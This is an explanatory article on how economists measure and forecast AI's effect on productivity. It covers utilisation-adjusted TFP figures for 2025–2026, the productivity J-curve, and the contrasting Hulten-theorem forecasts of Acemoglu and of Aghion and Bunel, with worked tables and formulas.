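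Nobody observes how intensively every firm works, so the economist John Fernald's method estimates it mainly from changes in hours per worker. The reasoning is that a firm with more orders than usual tends to lengthen its working week, run its machines longer and ask for more effort at the same time.

| Annual rate, % | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour productivity | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
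| TFP | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Utilisation | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Utilisation-adjusted TFP | 2.4 | 0.3 | −2.1 | −2.2 |

Over these four quarters, labour productivity grew about 2%, but utilisation-adjusted TFP fell about 0.4%, according to the San Francisco Fed's quarterly series. The Fed's labour productivity figures differ from the BLS's because the two measure output differently. Taken literally, the table means that firms produced more per hour only because they had more capital and used their capital and workers more intensively.

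The table is good evidence against a large AI boom in early 2026, but the exact figures can't be right as a measure of technology, because they would mean that American firms lost know-how at a rate of 2% a year. The last row includes any errors in output, hours or estimated utilisation. The series does not yet cover the strong third quarter of 2026.

The adjustment could also remove a real effect of AI. Suppose a hotel uses AI to predict cancellations and so fills 66 of its 100 rooms instead of 60, with the same staff working slightly longer shifts. The adjustment may attribute much of the extra output to utilisation, although the hotel needed the AI to fill the rooms. Demand for AI also keeps servers busy, which raises output but doesn't make its users more efficient.

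### The J-curve as an accounting error

The weak TFP figures may also understate AI's contribution because they leave out capital such as trained staff and redesigned work. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson estimate how much this omission makes measured TFP too low at first and too high later. By contrast, McElheran and colleagues think output really fell during the disruption at American factories.

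In a simplified form that holds recorded inputs constant, the error is:

**Measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (unrecorded capital's share of income × its growth) − (unrecorded investment's share of output × its growth)**

Suppose an economy normally produces 100 units of output from 100 units of labour and machines. In the first period, people spend 5% of their effort learning to use AI and redesigning their work. In the second, they return to normal production, and the new methods add 2 units of output.

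| | Before | First period: building | Second period: using |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded output | 100 | 95 | 102 |
| Unrecorded investment | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Recorded inputs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Services of unrecorded capital | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Measured TFP | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| True TFP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Measured TFP falls 5% and then rises 7%. With complete accounts, TFP would not change, because the economy first produces 5 units of a useful asset and then uses that asset to produce 2 more units of ordinary output. People are still better off in the second period, but the gain is a return on investment, not an increase in TFP.

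The error in measured growth depends on how fast unrecorded investment grows, not on how large it is. If people spent 5% of their effort on it every year, recorded output would always be too low, but this would not slow its growth. Data centres don't cause this error, however fast companies build them, because national accounts already record them as investment.

TFP growth fell by 0.7 points in 2025. The J-curve could be hiding a gain of that size, but only if unrecorded investment rose by 0.7% of output in a single year. The median firm planned to spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on AI in 2026, which is far too little. But employees' time could be enough. Wages are about 61% of costs, so 0.7% of output is worth about 1.15% of working time, or 28 minutes of a 40-hour week. If the average worker spent half an hour a week more than in 2024 learning to use AI or reorganising work around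 it, the J-curve could account for the whole fall. That seems high for an economy in which most firms barely use AI, but it isn't absurd, and nobody has measured it.

The J-curve gives less support to Brynjolfsson's claim that the harvest has begun. In the harvest phase, measured TFP growth should be too high, yet it was only 0.8% in 2025 and, by the San Francisco Fed's estimate, close to zero in the first half of 2026. The J-curve can help explain why AI's gains are still hard to see or why they suddenly look large, but not both for the same firms at the same time. Some firms could be harvesting while others are still building, in which case the two measurement errors would partly cancel out and national TFP growth would be a poor measure of AI's effect.

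Syverson warns that the early phase can last well over a decade and that the accumulated measurement error can exceed 10%. Slow growth in measured TFP therefore doesn't prove that AI has failed. But because this explanation fits both slow and fast growth for more than ten years, it needs a test that doesn't depend on waiting for measured growth to rise.

Researchers could use surveys of working time to check whether firms are making a large unrecorded investment in adopting AI. If employees report spending little more time on training and reorganisation than before, there is no such investment and so no hidden productivity boom. Researchers could also follow firms that retrained staff and reorganised early. These firms' measured TFP should rise above that of similar firms within a few years, as it may have done at the listed companies studied by Babina and colleagues. If it doesn't, either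 the investment produced nothing of value or the changes were never an investment.

The formula also implies a test for the whole economy. Once unrecorded investment stops growing, it no longer holds down measured TFP growth, even if firms keep spending at the new, higher level. The capital they have built should then push measured growth above the true rate. If the time and money firms put into adopting AI level off, and utilisation-adjusted TFP still grows no faster over the following years, the J-curve effect was not masking rapid productivity growth.

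## Two forecasts from one formula

In 2024, economists used the same formula to forecast how much AI would raise TFP over ten years, and their answers differed by a factor of about ten. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025, first released in 2024) puts the total gain at no more than 0.66%. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel 2024) puts it at 6.8%, or 0.68 percentage points a year.

AI has since become more capable and cheaper, as Aghion and Bunel assumed, but the measured savings from using it are still closer to Acemoglu's figure. With 2026 data, the formula gives a gain so far that is ahead of Acemoglu's pace but far behind Aghion and Bunel's.

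### Hulten's theorem and its four inputs

Both forecasts use Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, a small cost saving in one activity raises economy-wide TFP by the percentage saved multiplied by that activity's share of output. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of output and AI makes it 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.02 × 10% = 0.2%. Economists therefore don't need to trace how cheaper bookkeeping affects every other industry. The theorem assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale.

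To apply it to AI, the economists add up the savings across all the tasks that AI might do:

**TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × labour-cost saving × labour's share of cost**

A task is exposed if AI could do it or make it much faster, and worth automating if the AI costs less than the labour it saves. The last term turns a saving in labour costs into a saving in total costs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online tool, sets out the inputs side by side:

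| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour-cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

The share of exposed tasks matters most. If Aghion and Bunel had used Acemoglu's 20%, their forecast would have fallen from 6.8% to 2.3%. Using only his figure for tasks worth automating would have lowered it to 3.1%, and using only his labour-cost saving would have lowered it to 4.6%.

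Acemoglu's 20% comes from a study that rated individual tasks by whether a language model could greatly reduce the time they take. The 60% comes from a study that rated the abilities people need for their work. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the 60% isn't a share of GDP, but they assume the two are similar. That may overstate exposure, because an occupation can depend on abilities that AI has and still include many tasks that AI can't do. The cut-off for counting a worker as exposed also matters a lot. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that about 80% of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to language models, but only 19% have at least half exposed.

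Both forecasts base the share of tasks worth automating on a study of machine vision, which found that at current costs, automation would save American firms money on only 23% of suitable vision tasks. Acemoglu applies this figure to the whole decade, as if AI would get no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% after ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach 80%. The study is a reasonable guide for factory inspection cameras but a poor one for office chatbots, which need no cameras or installation.

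The labour-cost savings come from experiments on writing, customer support and programming. Acemoglu averages the results for writing and customer support. Aghion and Bunel add the programming experiment, which found the largest gain, and for customer support they use the gain after several months instead of the smaller initial gain.

Aghion and Bunel also give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, which they get by setting every input to its lowest value and then every input to its highest. Their "median estimate" of 0.68 is the product of the values they found most plausible, not the middle of a distribution.

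### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 changes

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, use almost the same formula with data up to mid-2026. They estimate that people use AI for kinds of task that make up 14% of all work, but that AI is involved only 10% of the time when someone does one of these tasks. If contract review is one of them, lawyers use AI for about one contract in ten. When people do use AI, the gain is 0.30 to 0.45 in logarithms, or 35% to 57% more output per hour. With labour at 60% of costs, the TFP gain so far is:

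**0.60 × 0.14 × 0.10 × (0.30 to 0.45) = 0.25% to 0.38%**

If TFP had risen by the same amount each year from the start of 2024, it would have gained about 0.17% by mid-2026 on Acemoglu's forecast and 1.7% on Aghion and Bunel's. This comparison is a little unfair to Aghion and Bunel, because new technologies usually spread slowly at first and then faster. That pattern is a more serious problem for Acemoglu's forecast, because the economy would already have had between 38% and 57% of his ten-year gain after a quarter of the time. His forecast can hold only if AI spreads slowly from now on.

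Adoption is the least certain of these inputs. Korinek and colleagues chose 10% partly by judgement. Surveys show that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, but those firms use it for only some of their work. Korinek and colleagues' figures imply that people do 1.4% of all work with AI (0.14 × 0.10). The Economist cites an estimate that 5.7% of American working hours involved generative AI by mid-2025, a year earlier. The difference may be partly because an hour "involving" AI can include only a few minutes of use.

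In February 2026, The Economist made a similar calculation for the previous year alone. The share of working hours involving generative AI had risen from 4.1% to 5.7%, and a review of studies in real workplaces had found average productivity gains of 15–30%. Multiplying the 1.6-point increase by those gains gives 0.24 to 0.48 percentage points, close to the published estimate of 0.25 to 0.5. The Economist called its figure "almost certainly too generous" because it assumes that workers put all the time they save to good use. The figure is also for labour productivity, and if labour is 60% of costs, the equivalent TFP gain is only about 0.15 to 0.3 points. On the other hand, the increase in AI use took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, so it may cover less than a full year of growth.

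The evidence on costs favours Aghion and Bunel. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, a spring 2026 review by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, compares a $349 graphics chip from 2007 with a $299 one from 2024 that does about 50 times as many calculations a second. The cost of a given amount of computing therefore fell by just over a fifth a year, almost exactly what Aghion and Bunel assumed. Better algorithms also halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. But AI agents use far more computing per task than a chatbot answering one question, and firms still have to pay people to check the results.

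Advances in AI also make the higher forecast more plausible. The study behind Acemoglu's 20% dates from 2023, and models can now complete some tasks that take hours. Still, Aghion and Bunel's 60% is a large share. Korinek and colleagues count all management, professional, sales and office jobs as cognitive work, and these employ 62.4% of American workers, so 60% would cover nearly all such work, or a smaller part of it plus some physical work. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI will affect 20%, 30% or 50% of tasks by 2030, depending on the scenario.

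Measured savings have changed least. Korinek and colleagues use gains from trials and from firms that are ahead in using AI. These gains are equivalent to cutting costs by 26% to 36%, compared with 27% for Acemoglu and 40% for Aghion and Bunel. Researchers who estimated time savings from conversations with Anthropic's Claude found a gain about four times as large on a logarithmic scale, which would make people nearly five times as productive. The lower figures are more useful for forecasting TFP, because a conversation doesn't show how long the user later spends checking and correcting the answer.

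The forecasts may not converge as AI improves. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) find that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not about how fast AI will improve. Two economists can agree that AI could do half of all office work and still disagree about how much of that work firms will give to AI and how firms will use the time saved.

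### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only savings in labour. If an AI controller cuts a chemical plant's steam use, or a camera lets a factory scrap less metal, TFP rises but the formula misses the gain. Both forecasts therefore leave out much of what industrial AI does. They also assume, like The Economist, that workers waste none of the time AI saves them.

Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes. Korinek and colleagues assume that when AI makes contract reviews cheaper, firms buy more of them but spend less on them in total. Contract reviews then become a smaller part of the economy, so further savings on them matter less. In the most extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all work by 2030 and more than doubles productivity on it. The simple formula gives a TFP gain of 0.144 in logarithms and the full model about 0.126, so even for a change this large, the formula's error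 is only about an eighth of its estimate.

*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar check by OECD economists. The OECD's forecast assumes that 30% of tasks are exposed, 20% of those are worth automating and costs fall 30%, which gives 0.18 percentage points a year over ten years. When the economists allowed for large changes and for barriers that keep workers and capital from moving between industries, the corrections were mostly small compared with the main effect.

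New products and reorganisation could matter more. The formula counts only the savings from doing today's tasks at lower cost, so it can't include products that don't exist yet or factories that no longer need some of their old tasks. Aghion and Bunel give the example of electricity. In factories powered by water or steam, machines stood along a central rotating shaft. Replacing the steam engine with an electric motor saved little while the shaft remained. The large gains began in the 1910s, when each machine had its own motor and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

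To include such changes, Aghion and Bunel also forecast by analogy. European labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points during the spread of electricity in the 1920s, and American growth by 0.8 points during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. They therefore expect AI to raise annual productivity growth by 0.8 to 1.3 points. This method includes the effects of new products and reorganisation, but it also attributes to the technology almost everything else that raised growth at the time, except recovery from the First World War, which they try to exclude by leaving out 1914 to 1920. It also relies on two technologies that economists remember because they succeeded.

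Aghion and Bunel give one reason even their formula may produce too high a forecast. A few large companies already control much of the data and computing power that AI needs, and could keep new competitors out. In their view, the dominance of large technology companies helped end the computer boom.

GDP forecasts can be much larger than TFP forecasts based on the same assumptions. In Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, AI raises TFP by 3.1% by 2030 but GDP by 8.3%, because firms also add a lot of capital.

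### AI that helps to make software and designs

Bontadini and colleagues use a different approach that counts AI's effect on innovation. They divide the economy into an upstream part, where people create intangible capital such as software, designs and marketing, and a downstream part, where people use it to make everything else. A car maker's design office is upstream and its assembly line is downstream.

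AI then raises labour productivity in two ways. The upstream part produces more from the same inputs. As a result, intangible capital becomes cheaper, so firms use more of it for each hour worked. In the long run:

**Extra labour productivity growth = (upstream share of output + intangible capital's share of income ÷ labour's share of income) × upstream's lead in TFP growth**

Suppose the upstream part makes up 15% of output, intangible capital earns 15% of income and labour earns 60%. If AI makes upstream TFP grow 2.5 percentage points a year faster than TFP elsewhere, labour productivity growth rises by (0.15 + 0.25) × 2.5 = 1 percentage point a year.

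Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI could add as much as 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. They expect less in Europe because in the 2010s its software producers had slower TFP growth and its firms added software more slowly.

They also expect AI to affect productivity sooner than steam did. Steam-engine making was about 0.2% of the British economy between 1760 and 1800, so even fast progress in steam added only 0.01 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Software and the services that deliver it already make up about 4% of some economies, a share that steam-engine making took about a century to reach.

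Bontadini and colleagues' evidence that AI has already had a large effect is weaker. They calculate that making and using software accounted for 1 percentage point of the 2% annual growth in American labour productivity from 2017 to 2024, up from 0.4 points in the previous five years. They use software as a proxy for AI, but software includes payroll programs, online shops and everything else that runs on code. They accept that further research is needed to show how much of the increase came from AI.

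Their estimate also can't be added to a task-based forecast, because much of the software they count would do the same tasks. To compare the two, we can divide a TFP forecast by labour's share, which allows for the extra capital that firms add in the long run. Aghion and Bunel's forecast of 0.68 points of TFP growth becomes about 1.2 points of labour productivity growth, and Acemoglu's becomes about 0.12. Bontadini and colleagues' forecast for the United States is therefore slightly lower than Aghion and Bunel's, even though it includes innovation. Like Acemoglu's, it leaves out the possibility that AI changes how science works.

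Korinek and colleagues include research in their model but find that it adds little by 2030. Even in their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas ends up only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. AI raises research spending only by the same percentage as it raises GDP, and the extra ideas take decades to build up. They also assume the extra research doesn't improve AI itself, so they think their estimate is probably a lower bound.

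### A one-off rise or lasting growth

Aghion and Bunel expect the use of AI in production to raise TFP growth only until the whole economy has adopted it. Suppose TFP would grow 1% a year without AI. On their forecast, it grows 1.68% a year for ten years and then returns to 1%, leaving output about 7% higher than without AI. If AI instead permanently raised growth to 1.2% by making research more productive, the gain would be only 2% after ten years but would pass 7% after about 34.

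Aghion and Bunel think that automating the production of ideas would raise growth permanently. In Korinek and colleagues' model, ideas get harder to find as their number grows, so a 1% rise in research spending eventually makes the stock of ideas about 0.35% larger, and then growth returns to its old rate. In this model, AI raises growth permanently only if it keeps increasing the amount of research.

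Baily and colleagues argue that two kinds of invention have long-lasting effects on growth. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, spread widely, lead to other inventions and keep improving, so each improvement starts a new round of gains. Inventions in the method of invention make research more efficient. Baily and colleagues find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is both. Half of American workers had used AI at work by late 2025, though only 13% used it daily. Developers have built on generative AI models to make coding assistants, agents that handle medical paperwork and tools for controlling robots, and the models keep getting cheaper to run.

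But an invention of both kinds doesn't guarantee lasting growth. Bontadini and colleagues also classify computers and communications technology as both, and computers kept improving after the boom. Yet in Aghion and Bunel's figures, American labour productivity growth rose from 1.4% to 2.2% a year during the boom, then fell to 1.0% between 2008 and 2017.

Firms that adopted AI early could provide a better test. If AI brings only a one-off gain, their productivity growth should return to normal while later adopters catch up. If it brings lasting growth, their productivity should rise again with each new generation of models, even after they stop finding new tasks for it.
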